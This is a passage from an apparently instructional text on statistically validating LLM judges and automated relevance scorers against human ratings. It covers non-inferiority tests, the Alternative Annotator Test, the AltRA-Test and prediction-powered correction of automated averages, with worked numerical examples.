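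This takes fewer human ratings than comparing the systems by human scores alone. If r is 0.8 and both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1, the differences between them have a standard deviation of about 0.63. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point difference in bias at the 5% level, people need to rate about 70 results from each system. For a difference of 0.1, they need to rate more than 600. Small validation samples that mix many systems can't rule out biases large enough to change the order of close competitors. (With the same ratings, a researcher can also correct the automated averages.)

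The correlation within each system's results is also worth reporting, because the scorer may have the same average error for two systems but fail to distinguish good results from bad ones for one of them. This can happen when that system has already sorted its results with a similar model. It matters to anyone who uses the labels for individual items.

All the systems in a comparison should have labels from the same source. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* advises against keeping the existing human grades and letting a model fill the gaps for a new system. Suppose people have graded all of the old system's results but only 70% of the new one's, and the model's grades are half a point too high. The new system's average grade will then be 0.15 points too high. Treating the ungraded results as irrelevant would instead penalise the new system. Researchers can avoid both problems by having the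 model grade everything, so that it inflates both systems' grades, or by having people grade the missing results.

New kinds of system need fresh human ratings, because the scorer may make different errors on them than on the systems used to validate it. Fresh ratings are especially important when a system contains the scoring model or a close relative, or was trained on the scorer's labels. They are also needed when many of a system's top results are passages that no earlier system returned, as with Rank1, or when automated scores rise well above the range in the original validation. In the simulation by Clarke and Dietz, human ratings of even one of the twelve nearly perfect systems would have revealed the problem.

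## Statistical tests for replacing a human rater

After measuring a scorer's correlation, bias and errors, a researcher must still decide whether it can replace human raters. The simplest rule is a fixed cut-off, such as an r of at least 0.80. But r also depends on how varied the items are and how reliable the human ratings are, so the same cut-off can be too lenient for one task and impossible to meet for another.

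It makes more sense to compare the scorer with a person doing the same job. Several statistical tests now do this and give a yes-or-no answer.

### Thresholds in essay scoring

Testing companies had to decide whether to replace human raters when computers began to grade essays. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, proposed criteria that became common rules of thumb. The quadratic weighted kappa or r between automated and human scores should be at least 0.70; an r of 0.70 means that the two sets of scores share about half of their variance. The value should also be no more than 0.10 below that for two human raters. The average automated and human scores should differ by no more than 0.15 standard deviations.

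The second and third criteria fix weaknesses of a simple cut-off. If two human raters' scores correlate at 0.85, a scorer whose scores correlate with theirs at 0.72 meets the first criterion but fails the second. The third detects a constant shift in scores, which does not affect r.

The first criterion is still a fixed cut-off. If two people correlate at 0.65, a scorer that correlates with them at 0.68 fails, although it does better than a second person. The criteria also don't account for sampling error. With 100 essays, an r of 0.72 has a 95% interval of about 0.61 to 0.80, so a scorer can pass or fail by chance.

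### Non-inferiority

A non-inferiority test deals with both problems. Medical researchers use such tests when they would accept a new treatment even if it were slightly less effective than the standard one, because it is cheaper or easier. They decide beforehand how much effectiveness they are willing to lose, which is called the non-inferiority margin, ε. The new treatment passes only if the data rule out a loss as large as ε.

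For relevance scores, let Q_h be the quality of a typical human rater's scores, such as their agreement with other raters, and let Q_s be the same for the scorer. The two hypotheses are

H₀: Q_s ≤ Q_h − ε  and  H₁: Q_s > Q_h − ε

The test's null hypothesis (H₀) is that the scorer is unacceptably worse than a person, and the researcher needs evidence to reject it. An ordinary significance test instead assumes that the two are equally good. A researcher who finds no significant difference may conclude that the scorer is as good as a person, but with few enough items, almost any scorer would get this result.

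Suppose the scorer's rate of agreement with other raters is 3 percentage points lower than a person's, the standard error of this difference is 5 points, and the non-inferiority margin is 10 points. The difference is far from statistically significant, but the one-sided 95% limit for the loss is 3 + 1.645 × 5, or 11.2 points, so the scorer fails the non-inferiority test. With four times as many items and the same difference, the limit would be 7.1 points and the scorer would pass. A small sample makes this test harder to pass, which gives researchers a reason to collect more ratings.

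### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, apply this idea to each human rater in turn. They recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. The test has five steps.

1. Leave out one rater. For each item that this person rated, measure how far their score is from the other raters' scores, and do the same for the automated score. With categories, the measure is the share of other raters who chose the same category. With numerical scores, it is the root mean squared difference.
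2. Count the items on which the scorer was at least as close to the others as the left-out rater was, and the items on which the rater was at least as close as the scorer. A tie counts for both.
3. Subtract the scorer's share of items from the rater's share. Since ties cancel out, this is the share of items on which the rater was strictly closer minus the share on which the scorer was. Use a one-sided t-test to check whether this lead is below the margin ε.
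4. Repeat this for every rater and correct the p-values for the number of tests.
5. Calculate the *winning rate*, the share of raters for whom the test rejected H₀. The scorer passes if this is at least 0.5.

For example, suppose raters A, B and C give a passage the grades 1, 2 and 3, and the scorer gives it a 2.

| Rater left out | Other two grades | Rater's distance | Scorer's distance | Closer |
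|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (grade 1) | 2 and 3 | 1.58 | 0.71 | Scorer |
| B (grade 2) | 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| C (grade 3) | 1 and 2 | 1.58 | 0.71 | Scorer |

Now suppose that the three raters and the scorer have graded 100 passages, the margin is 0.15, and the counts are as follows.

| Rater left out | Scorer closer | Tie | Rater closer | Rater's lead | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 55 | 20 | −0.05 | 0.002 |
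| B | 20 | 58 | 22 | 0.02 | 0.024 |
| C | 15 | 55 | 30 | 0.15 | 0.5 |

At the usual 5% level, the scorer would win against A and B and pass. But the three tests use overlapping data, and each is another chance of a false win. The test therefore uses the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false wins among all wins. It sorts the m p-values and compares the i-th smallest with

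(i/m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)

For three raters, the p-value limits are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. Only A's is within its limit, so the winning rate is 1/3 and the scorer fails. If 200 passages gave the same proportions, B's p-value would fall to about 0.003 and the scorer would pass.

The winning rate is too coarse for comparing several scorers, so Calderon and colleagues use the average advantage probability, which is the share of items on which the scorer was at least as close as the rater, averaged over all raters. In the example, it is the average of 80%, 78% and 70%, or 76%. They prove that a scorer that always gave the panel's average score would reach 100%.

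A scorer that uses decimals can win items that would otherwise be ties. For example, if the other two raters give 2 and 3, a left-out rater who must use whole grades can get no closer than 0.71, while a scorer that gives 2.5 has a distance of 0.5. Rounding the scorer's output to the raters' scale makes the comparison fairer.

When only the order of the items matters, Calderon and colleagues suggest converting each rater's scores and the automated scores to ranks, then applying the same steps. A scorer that is always one point too high would then not be penalized, which is appropriate for training a ranking model.

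### Why r and the test disagree

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. Two of them show that r is a poor predictor of the test's outcome. In the first, volunteers from an online AI community rated the quality of prompts for language models, and in the second, undergraduates scored five features of skin lesions in photographs. The margin was 0.15 in both.

| Task and judge | r with people | Average r between two people | Raters beaten | Result |
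|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, GPT-4o-mini | 0.46 | 0.41 | 12 of 13 | Pass |
| Prompts, GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.41 | 9 of 13 | Pass |
| Skin lesions, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.77 | 1 of 6 | Fail |
| Skin lesions, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.77 | 6 of 6 | Pass |

GPT-4o-mini passes the test with an r of 0.46, while Gemini 1.5 Flash fails with 0.70. This is partly because people agree much less about prompts than about lesions, so the human standard is lower. But that can't explain the difference between the two lesion results, where r increases by only 0.03 while the number of wins rises from one to six.

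The lesion figures also combine five features with different scales: the number of colours runs from 1 to 6, and the other four features run from 0 to 2. Any judge that knows these ranges will get some correlation even if it can't tell one lesion from another, just as a scorer can raise its pooled r by recognising which queries have better results. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, r on the single features was between 0.15 and 0.63, compared with 0.70 when pooled.

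Pooling data across criteria can also make the test's result misleading. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six raters on the combined data, but it beat none of them on the irregularity of a lesion's border and only one on asymmetry. It passed on the other three features. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each criterion separately.

The rankings of the judges by r and by the test's advantage probability differ most on SummEval, the collection of rated news summaries, where the order is largely reversed (Kendall's τ of about −0.5). Mistral 7B has the lowest r of the six models there, 0.12, but the highest advantage probability, 0.62. Elsewhere the two rankings are mostly similar.

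The three experts gave 89% of summaries a 5 for consistency with the article. Mistral gave a 5 to 97% of them, so it usually matched or tied with the experts. It beat all three experts on this criterion, although its correlation (r) was only 0.10. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.62, but it gave a 5 to only 34% of the summaries and beat none of the experts.

Calderon and colleagues see this as a strength of their test, because it detects a mismatch in the grades that r misses. It did so for GPT-4o, whose grades were clearly too low. But Mistral's grades would barely help someone find the few inaccurate summaries, and r is the better indicator of that problem.

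Calderon and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and note that a judge that gave every summary a 5 would pass. They address this by weighting each item by the inverse of how common its majority grade is. The majority grades for consistency were 1, 2, 3 and 5, so each grade would get a quarter of the total weight. A judge that always answered 5 would then do badly on items carrying three quarters of the weight.

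GPT-4o's problem was easier to fix. With four graded examples in the prompt, the share of summaries it gave a 5 rose from 34% to 66%, and the share for the smaller GPT-4o-mini rose from 31% to 84%. In repeated samples of 100 ratings covering all four criteria, GPT-4o-mini's average winning rate rose from 0 to 0.77, while its r rose only from 0.49 to 0.60. Adding examples to the prompt can thus turn a clear failure into a likely pass without a large change in correlation.

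### Swapping one rating in a panel

The Alternative Annotator Test needs raters who have each scored at least about 30 items, because it runs a separate test for each rater. Crowdworkers often rate only a few items, and many public datasets don't record who gave which rating. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), including all three developers of the earlier test, present a version without this requirement.

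The AltRA-Test checks whether a panel of raters agrees less when the scorer takes one person's place.

1. Draw as many items as the dataset contains, with replacement, so that some items appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each item, draw three human ratings.
3. Calculate the agreement of these all-human panels, R_h. The usual measure is Krippendorff's α.
4. In each panel, replace one randomly chosen human rating with the automated one and calculate the agreement again. Call this R_m.
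5. Calculate R_m − R_h + 0.1 × (1 − R_h).
6. Repeat everything a few hundred times. The scorer passes if the result of step 5 is above zero in at least about 95% of the repetitions.

The last term in step 5 is the margin. Since 1 − R_h is the disagreement among people, the margin allows the scorer to increase the panel's disagreement by up to 10%. For a panel of k people instead of three, Omar and colleagues multiply the margin by 3/k, because one rating has less influence on a larger panel.

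A short calculation shows what this margin means for the scorer itself. A panel of three contains three pairs. After the swap, one pair still consists of two people and the other two each consist of a person and the scorer. If the scorer uses each grade as often as people do, R_m is simply the average agreement of the three pairs. The panel's disagreement then rises by 10% when the scorer disagrees with a person 15% more than two people disagree with each other. The lowest acceptable agreement between the scorer and one person is therefore

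R_h − 0.15 × (1 − R_h)

| Agreement among people | Margin for the panel | Lowest acceptable agreement of the mixed panel | Lowest acceptable agreement of scorer and one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.885 |
| 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.035 |

These limits leave out sampling error, so in practice a scorer has to do somewhat better. When two raters' numerical grades have the same average and spread, their agreement is about the same as their correlation. So under the same rule, a scorer might need an r of almost 0.9 with a single rater in one study and less than 0.1 in another. In the last row, even a scorer that ignored the passages entirely would be within the margin.

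The AltRA-Test also differs from the Statistical Turing Test, which Jiaman He and co-workers proposed in 2025. As Omar and colleagues describe it, that test replaces all of each person's ratings in turn with the scorer's and checks whether the panel's agreement stays the same within a margin. It derives this margin from the difference in agreement between two groups of people. Because it is an equivalence test, a scorer fails if it either lowers or raises agreement too much.

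Failing a scorer for raising agreement makes sense in a study of how people differ, because overly uniform ratings would hide those differences, but it makes little sense when one only wants good relevance scores. When Omar and colleagues changed their own test into an equivalence test with the same margin, its acceptance rate for scorers that were better than people fell from 98% to 3%.

### Evidence that the AltRA-Test works

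Nobody knows the correct grades for real relevance ratings, so it is hard to tell whether a test made the right decision. Omar and colleagues therefore simulated items with a known correct label. Six simulated human raters each gave the correct label with some probability and otherwise picked one at random, weighted by how common each label was. The simulated scorer did the same but was either more or less accurate than the human raters.

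With 200 items and four possible labels, the AltRA-Test accepted 98% of the scorers that were more accurate than people and about 1% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the more accurate ones. At every rate of wrong acceptances below 5%, it accepted more of the more accurate scorers than the Alternative Annotator Test or a one-sided version of the Statistical Turing Test did. Omar and colleagues suspect this is because it uses all the ratings in one calculation instead of splitting them by rater.

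The test did less well with yes-or-no labels, accepting only 82% of the better scorers with 200 items. The simulation also left out the hardest cases, where people and the scorer differ only slightly in noise. Any difference was at least 0.1, so we don't know how often the test would accept a scorer only a little worse than people. A non-inferiority test should accept some of these scorers, since its margin is meant to allow for small shortfalls.

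Omar and colleagues then applied the test to 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, using up to 300 items from each dataset. Not every model could process every kind of data, which left 201 combinations of model and dataset. Models prompted to reason before answering passed in 71 of these (35%). With the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination, they passed in 95 (47%). The second figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose the best method using the same items as the test.

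Whether a model passed depended more on the dataset than on the model. Every model passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews, and none passed on ratings of persuasiveness or of how lonely a writer seemed. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompting method, including SummEval, where none of the 2024 models had passed the earlier test without examples in the prompt. In 49 of the 71 passes, adding the model raised the panel's agreement, so the model agreed with the panel more than another person would have.

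About 100 items were often enough for a model to pass. Among models that passed with 300 items, the median number needed was 111, and for nearly all models the average was between 70 and 150. These figures exclude models that failed with 300 items, some of which might pass with more.

One real dataset, CIFAR-10H, has known labels for its small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cats and trucks. The average person labels 94% of them correctly. Omar and colleagues tested 45 combinations of model and prompting method. Nine were at least as accurate as people, and eight of those passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

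The CIFAR-10H result is reassuring, but the task is unusually clear-cut: human raters agreed with an α of 0.88. Relevance is much harder to agree on, and the result doesn't show how the test performs when careful raters disagree.

The two replacement tests also disagree fairly often. On the nine datasets where both could be run, they gave different results for 26 of 94 combinations of model and dataset. For ratings of irony, the AltRA-Test accepted nine of 11 models and the older test accepted none. On SummEval, the older test accepted six models and the AltRA-Test only two.

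One likely reason is that the older test counts how often the scorer is closer than a person, but not by how much. A scorer that is often slightly closer but makes a few huge errors can pass it, whereas Krippendorff's α for ordered grades penalises large errors more heavily. The AltRA-Test is the better choice for a researcher who can't tolerate large errors.

### Limits of the tests

Researchers choose the margin themselves. For the older test, Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for expert raters, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers. When they varied the margin for four models, almost all passed on every dataset with a margin above 0.3 and failed on nearly every dataset with a margin below 0.05. Between those values, whether a model passes can depend on the margin chosen.

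One objection is that these suggestions are most lenient where the human ratings are best. Calderon and colleagues reply that experts are expensive and sometimes unavailable, so replacing them saves more, and that their reliable ratings already set a high standard. They accept any margin the researcher can justify, and suggest considering the consequences of mistakes, among other things. A margin of 0.2 would be hard to defend for labels that decide which medical answers patients see. The researcher should choose the margin before seeing the results.

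Omar and colleagues chose the AltRA-Test's 10% margin from their simulations, which makes it seem less arbitrary. But those simulations can only show which margin separates better from worse scorers under the assumed errors, not how much extra disagreement is acceptable in a particular project.

Whether a model passes depends on who the raters are. Neither test checks whether the panel rates what the researcher wants to measure, and a panel can be reliable without doing so, as the SummEval crowdworkers were. Weak raters also make the older test easier to pass, and Calderon and colleagues admit that someone could exploit this. They ask researchers to describe their raters, publish the ratings and report how well the raters agree. If agreement is low, they also ask for a margin below 0.1 and more items.

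A model can pass when compared with a mixed panel of raters but fail when compared with one demographic group. Omar and colleagues used a dataset in which 123 people of known age, education, gender and race judged the safety of chatbot conversations. Four models passed with panels drawn from all the raters. When the researchers tested the models against each of 13 demographic groups separately, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them. The other three narrowly failed among Latinx raters.

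**A random scorer can pass when human raters barely agree.** The earlier calculation implies that a scorer whose ratings are unrelated to the items falls within the AltRA-Test's margin when human agreement is below about 0.13. In the simulations, a random scorer never passed when human agreement was between 0.1 and 0.2. It passed in 6% to 12% of runs when agreement was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% when agreement was below 0.05.

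Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2. Five of their 20 datasets, which they include for completeness, fall below this threshold. One of the five contains ratings of synthetic speech with an α of 0.05, and all seven audio models passed on it with their best prompts. Passing means that a model is about as good as another person from the panel, which shows little here because the panel members barely agreed with one another.

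If people and the scorer both give a passage too much credit because it repeats the query, they agree with each other and the scorer does well. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that no test based on human ratings can avoid this. In one simulation, they gave each item a wrong label that both people and the scorer tended to choose. The AltRA-Test still separated more accurate scorers from less accurate ones, but it could not detect the shared error.

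The test can also fail a scorer that is better than the human raters. When only the simulated people tended to choose the wrong label, the share of better scorers that passed fell from 100% to 91%. A scorer that predicts searchers' preferences better than the raters do, as GPT-4 apparently did at Bing, could fail for the same reason.

Both tests compare the scorer with a single person, so a pass supports using it where one person would have rated each item. To replace a panel's average, the scorer would have to be clearly better than the panel's typical member. Suppose one rater has a reliability of 0.5, so the average of three has a reliability of 0.75. A scorer that is just as good as one rater could pass both tests, but using it instead of all three would lower the reliability of the final scores from 0.75 to 0.5. Running it three times would help only if its errors changed from run to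 run.

**A scorer can pass a test on items and still rank systems wrongly.** Suppose a scorer does exactly as well as people on 95% of the items, but the other 5% all come from system A, and it gives each of those an extra point. If people are closer than the scorer on all of A's results, their lead in the older test rises only from 0 to 0.05. With a margin of 0.15 and a few hundred items, the scorer would normally pass, even though the extra point could move A from the middle of the ranking to the top.

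Calderon and colleagues recommend a separate test for each subject area in which a scorer will work, with one correction across all the p-values. To check the scorer on each system, calculating its average error per system is more direct than treating each system as a subject area. Testing each system separately would also require every rater to rate at least 30 results from each system, or 600 for 20 systems.

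### A benchmark of German law exams

In the German legal benchmark BenGER, scores from the judge, GPT-5.4-mini, correlated with the average human mark at r = 0.76. Nagl and colleagues also applied the Alternative Annotator Test, their main criterion for whether the judge can replace a reviewer. Five reviewers marked 45 exam answers without knowing who had written them, and each answer received three marks. A third of the answers came from people working alone, a third from people using AI, and a third from language models.

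The human reviewers' highest and lowest marks for the same answer were, on average, 23.9 points apart on the 100-point scale. The judge's average error was 10.8 points, and its marks were neither higher nor lower overall than the reviewers'. By these figures, the judge looks much like another reviewer.

GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each beat three of the five reviewers on the answers written by people, with a margin of 0.15, and passed the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each beat two reviewers and failed. Two open models beat at most one and also failed. All six judges did worse on the answers written by language models, where GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate fell from 0.60 to 0.

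Nagl and colleagues also compared the judge with the expert who wrote each exam question, using a margin of 0.20. They call this margin stricter, but a larger margin makes the test easier to pass. Even so, the judge passed only on answers written by people.

Neither the passes nor the failures are conclusive, because each reviewer marked between 7 and 21 answers in a given comparison, far fewer than the recommended 50 to 100. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate of 0.60 runs from 0.15 to 0.95, and Nagl and colleagues call the result promising but not established. The winning rate of 0 comes from only about nine answers per reviewer, so few that a judge as good as the reviewers could easily fail to beat any of them.

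The benchmark is mainly meant to rank 12 AI systems, so language models wrote most of the answers the judge marks. The other five judges ranked these systems in almost the same order as GPT-5.4-mini (Spearman's ρ of 0.92 to 0.97), but they could share its errors. More human marks for answers written by language models would help most in settling whether the judge can replace a reviewer for them.

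## Combining automated scores with a smaller set of human ratings

A researcher who wants an average or a difference can use automated scores without deciding whether they can replace human ratings entirely. The scorer can grade everything, people can grade a random part of it, and the researcher can use the human grades to correct the automated average. The square of Pearson's r is then exactly the share of human ratings that the scorer saves.

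Replacing human ratings entirely does much worse. Suppose human scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the scorer is 0.2 too high on average. The average of n human ratings has an expected squared error of 1/n. The automated average stays about 0.2 too high however many scores it includes, so its expected squared error never falls below 0.04, or 1/25. Unlimited automated scores therefore estimate the mean no better than 25 human ratings. With a bias of 0.1 they match 100 ratings, and with a bias of 0.5 only four.

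The research group described earlier validated its scorer on 300 passages before grading the other 19,700 automatically. The 300 human ratings alone give a better estimate of average relevance than all the automated scores do, unless the scorer's bias is below about 0.06.

### False conclusions from uncorrected labels

Many studies use automated labels to compare groups of texts, and a small error in one group can produce a false finding. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 texts, and people would label 300 texts in each group relevant. A model gives the same labels, except that it also labels 50 irrelevant texts in the second group relevant. It agrees with people on 97.5% of the texts, but its labels show 30% relevant in the first group and 35% in the second, a statistically significant difference (p ≈ 0.02).

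Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science research and had 18 language models label the texts, with several prompts for each task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses twice, once with human labels and once with the models' labels. One hypothesis was that the election manifestos of Britain's Conservatives contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour's.

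With labels from GPT-4o, the best of the models, 26% of the differences that were not significant under human labels became significant. Of the differences that were significant under human labels, 32% were no longer significant and another 4% reversed direction. Baumann and colleagues gave the two groups equal weight and put the overall risk of a wrong conclusion at 31%, compared with about 50% for the smallest models. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by 40% on average.

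Accurate labels reduced the risk of wrong conclusions but did not remove it. In one task, a model with a 93% F1 score (a common measure of labelling accuracy) still led to wrong conclusions half the time. How well people agreed with each other on a task did not predict the risk, and passing the Alternative Annotator Test did not guarantee correct conclusions.

These rates partly depend on how the study defines an error. A p-value of 0.04 under human labels and 0.06 under automated ones counts as a wrong conclusion, although the two results are nearly the same. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold, but they also occurred far from it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes, but the example above shows that very few mistakes are enough to produce a wrong conclusion.

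### The corrected estimate

Let N be the number of items that the scorer grades and n the number that people also rate, chosen at random from the N. As before, x is a human score and y an automated one. The simplest correction takes the scorer's average over all items and adds the average difference between human and automated scores on the rated ones:

estimate = ȳ_N + (x̄ₙ − ȳₙ)

Suppose the scorer's average over all 20,000 passages is 1.90. On the 300 that people also rated, the scorer's average is 1.85 and the human average is 1.45. The scorer is 0.40 too high on these passages, so subtracting 0.40 from 1.90 gives a corrected estimate of 1.50.

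The estimate can also be written as x̄ₙ + (ȳ_N − ȳₙ), the human average plus a small adjustment that provides the extra precision. The automated scores average 0.05 lower on the 300 passages than on the whole collection, which suggests that the randomly drawn passages are slightly less relevant than the collection and that the human average of 1.45 is a little too low.

How much of that 0.05 to add depends on how well the scorer predicts human scores. With a weight w on the scorer, the estimate becomes

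estimate = x̄ₙ + w(ȳ_N − ȳₙ)

Let σ² be the variance of the human scores, s_y² that of the automated scores, and s_xy their covariance. Since the rated items are a random part of the whole, the variance of ȳ_N − ȳₙ is s_y²(1/n − 1/N), and its covariance with x̄ₙ is −s_xy(1/n − 1/N). The variance of the estimate is therefore

σ²/n − (2w s_xy − w² s_y²)(1/n − 1/N)

This is smallest when w = s_xy/s_y², the slope of the straight line that best predicts human scores from automated ones. Substituting this value and using r² = s_xy²/(σ² s_y²) gives

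variance = σ²[(1 − r²)/n + r²/N]

The scorer predicts a share r² of the variance in human scores, and all N items provide information about that share. Only the n human ratings provide information about the remaining 1 − r².

If r is 0.8 and both standard deviations are 1 in the example, the best weight is 0.8 and the estimate is 1.49. Its 95% interval runs from 1.42 to 1.56, compared with 1.34 to 1.56 for the 300 human ratings alone. The combined estimate is about as precise as one from 810 human ratings without the scorer. The uncorrected automated average has a much narrower interval, 1.89 to 1.91, but it is centered on the wrong value.

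| r | Share of human ratings saved, N very large | What 200 human ratings are worth, N very large | What they are worth, N = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 220 | 218 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 267 | 258 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 392 | 358 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 1,053 | 738 |

A constant bias has no effect here, because it raises ȳ_N and ȳₙ equally and cancels out. Scores that are too bunched or too spread out don't matter either, because the weight adjusts for them. Since r ignores both kinds of error, it is the right measure for this purpose. As Gao and colleagues point out, the two sets of scores need not share a scale, and a scorer with a negative correlation saves as many ratings as one with a positive correlation of the same size.

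Spearman's ρ can't replace r in the formula. The earlier scorer that put every passage but the best one close to 0 had a ρ of 1 but an r of only 0.75, so each human rating would count as about 2.3 ratings. The researcher could raise r by first converting the scores with a curve fitted on other items.

### Conditions for the correction

People must rate a random sample of the passages, not only those on which the scorer seems least certain, because its errors on those are not typical. Suppose the scorer is half a point too high on a difficult fifth of the passages and right on the rest, so that its true bias over all the passages is 0.1. If people rate only the difficult passages, a correction with a weight of 1 subtracts 0.5 and leaves the estimate 0.4 too low. Researchers can still oversample difficult passages if they know each passage's chance of selection and weight it accordingly.

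Researchers must also finalize the scorer before using the ratings to correct its scores. If they pick the prompt that best fits the 300 ratings, the scorer's errors will be smaller on those passages than on others, and the correction will be too small. For the same reason, they can't safely use ratings from last year's queries to correct scores on this year's.

The r in the formula has to be the correlation for the quantity the researcher is estimating. To estimate one system's average score, the researcher needs the r among that system's own results, which may be well below an r pooled over many systems. To estimate the difference between two systems that answer the same queries, the researcher needs the correlation between the difference in human scores and the difference in automated scores. In the translation data described earlier, this correlation was between 0.17 and 0.25 for an average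 scorer, so it would save only about 3% to 6% of the human ratings in a comparison. Gao and colleagues propose choosing scorers by the square of this correlation, averaged over all pairs of systems.

Comparing systems in this way also corrects for a scorer that is biased towards one of them, provided that people rate a random sample of each system's results. The correction then removes the scorer's bias for each system separately.

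### From control variates to prediction-powered inference

The idea is older than language models. Statisticians reduce random error in simulations with control variates, quantities that have a known average and correlate with the quantity being estimated. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) applied this method to scoring machine-written text in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*. They collected about 10,000 human judgments of summaries and answers to questions, and combined them with the automated measures of the time, which mostly counted words shared with a reference text.

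Adding automated scores reduced the number of human judgments needed by only 7% to 13%. For one question-answering system, r between the automated and human scores was 0.31, for which the formula predicts a reduction of about 10%. The same measure agreed well with human ratings when whole systems were compared, so a researcher who looked only at the system-level correlation would have expected a much larger reduction.

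Chaganty and colleagues also proved that no unbiased estimate from the same data can do better in the worst case, so a cleverer formula would not have helped. The remaining options are a better scorer and less noisy human ratings. In their notation, σ_f² is the variance of the items' true scores, σ_a² the variance of the raters' errors, and ρ_f (a Pearson correlation) the scorer's correlation with the true scores. With many automated scores, the variance of the estimate is

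[σ_f²(1 − ρ_f²) + σ_a²]/n

Even a perfect scorer leaves a variance of σ_a²/n. This matches the earlier result if r is the observed correlation with single human ratings. Correcting r for rater noise is useful for judging the scorer, but here it would overstate how many ratings the scorer saves. For example, if one rating has a reliability of 0.5, no scorer can save more than half the ratings.

The formula implies that, for a fixed number of ratings, rating more passages gives a better estimate of an average than rating each passage several times. Suppose there is money for 600 ratings with a reliability of 0.5, and the scorer's correlation with the true scores is 0.9. Rating 600 passages once each gives an estimate as good as 1,008 single ratings would without the scorer. Rating 200 passages three times each gives an estimate only as good as 764 single ratings would. Several ratings per passage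 are still useful for measuring how reliable the raters are.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave the approach its current name and extended it to medians, regression coefficients and many other quantities. They use the few trusted measurements to estimate the error that the predictions introduce into the result, which they call the rectifier, and then subtract it. The resulting confidence intervals are valid whatever model makes the predictions, as long as the measured and unmeasured items come from the same population. They tested the method on data from several fields, including astronomy, ecology and protein research. They acknowledge that survey statisticians already knew the version for averages as the difference estimator.

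The original version always gives the automated scores a weight of 1. If the automated scores and human ratings have the same spread, this makes the estimate less precise than human ratings alone whenever r is below 0.5. With r = 0.4, for example, 200 human ratings would give only as much precision as 167 used alone. A follow-up called PPI++ added the adjustable weight.

### A scorer no better than the system it judges

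The savings given by the formula are limited when the system is at least as accurate as its judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, considered evaluations in which each answer is either right or wrong and an LLM judge decides which. They proved that if the judge is correct at least half the time, but no more often than the system, r² is at most 0.5. The judge can then reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half, however many answers it marks.

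The limit follows from the formula because r can't be high. If a system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge makes ten errors, the judge makes as many errors as there are wrong answers to find.

| The judge's ten errors | Agreement with the true labels | r | What 100 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 10 right answers | 90% | 0.67 | 180 |
| Rejects 5 right answers, accepts 5 wrong ones | 90% | 0.44 | 125 |
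| Rejects 1 right answer, accepts 9 wrong ones | 90% | 0.19 | 104 |

The first row is the best case, and its r² is only 0.44. The judge rejects every wrong answer, but half of the answers it rejects are right. The rows also show that the agreement rate is a poor guide to the savings. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can have any agreement rate from 50% to just below 100% and still save nothing.

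Experiments with models from 2023 and 2024 tested this limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, leading models used as judges saved less than half of the labels for every system except Llama 2 7B, which was far weaker than its judges. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 came close to saving half in some cases but never did. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no increased the savings slightly.

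To cut the number of human labels by more than half, the judge must make clearly fewer mistakes than the system it scores. If it makes half as many, the number of labels needed can fall to a quarter at best, instead of half. A judge can be more accurate than the system when checking an answer is easier than producing one, or when the system is weak.

The theorem often doesn't apply to search evaluation. If 40% of an engine's results are relevant and the judge is right about 80% of all results, the judge is more accurate than the engine in the theorem's sense, so the theorem's limit doesn't apply. But if the judge makes both kinds of error equally often, r is 0.58, and the judge still saves only a third of the labels, less than half, because it isn't accurate enough.

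### How many human ratings to keep

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the same variance formula to plan studies. Kim objects that researchers usually collect human ratings to justify the LLM judge and then leave them out of the main analysis, and proposes making them the basis of the result instead. The researcher first decides how many human ratings, n\*, would give the desired precision without a judge. Solving the formula for n gives the number still needed with one:

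n = (1 − r²) / (1/n\* − r²/N)

If n\* is 200, r² is 0.70 and the judge scores 2,000 items, 65 human ratings are enough. More automated scores would barely help, since the number of human ratings needed can't fall below 200 × 0.30, or 60. Kim's 0.70 is the squared correlation, so r is 0.84. If r itself were 0.70, the researcher would need 108 human ratings.

The plan depends on an estimate of r from a pilot study, which is imprecise if the pilot is small. With 50 items and an observed r of 0.84, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.73 to 0.91. If the true value is 0.73, the 65 ratings will be equivalent to about 135 instead of 200. Kim recommends planning with a cautiously low value of r.

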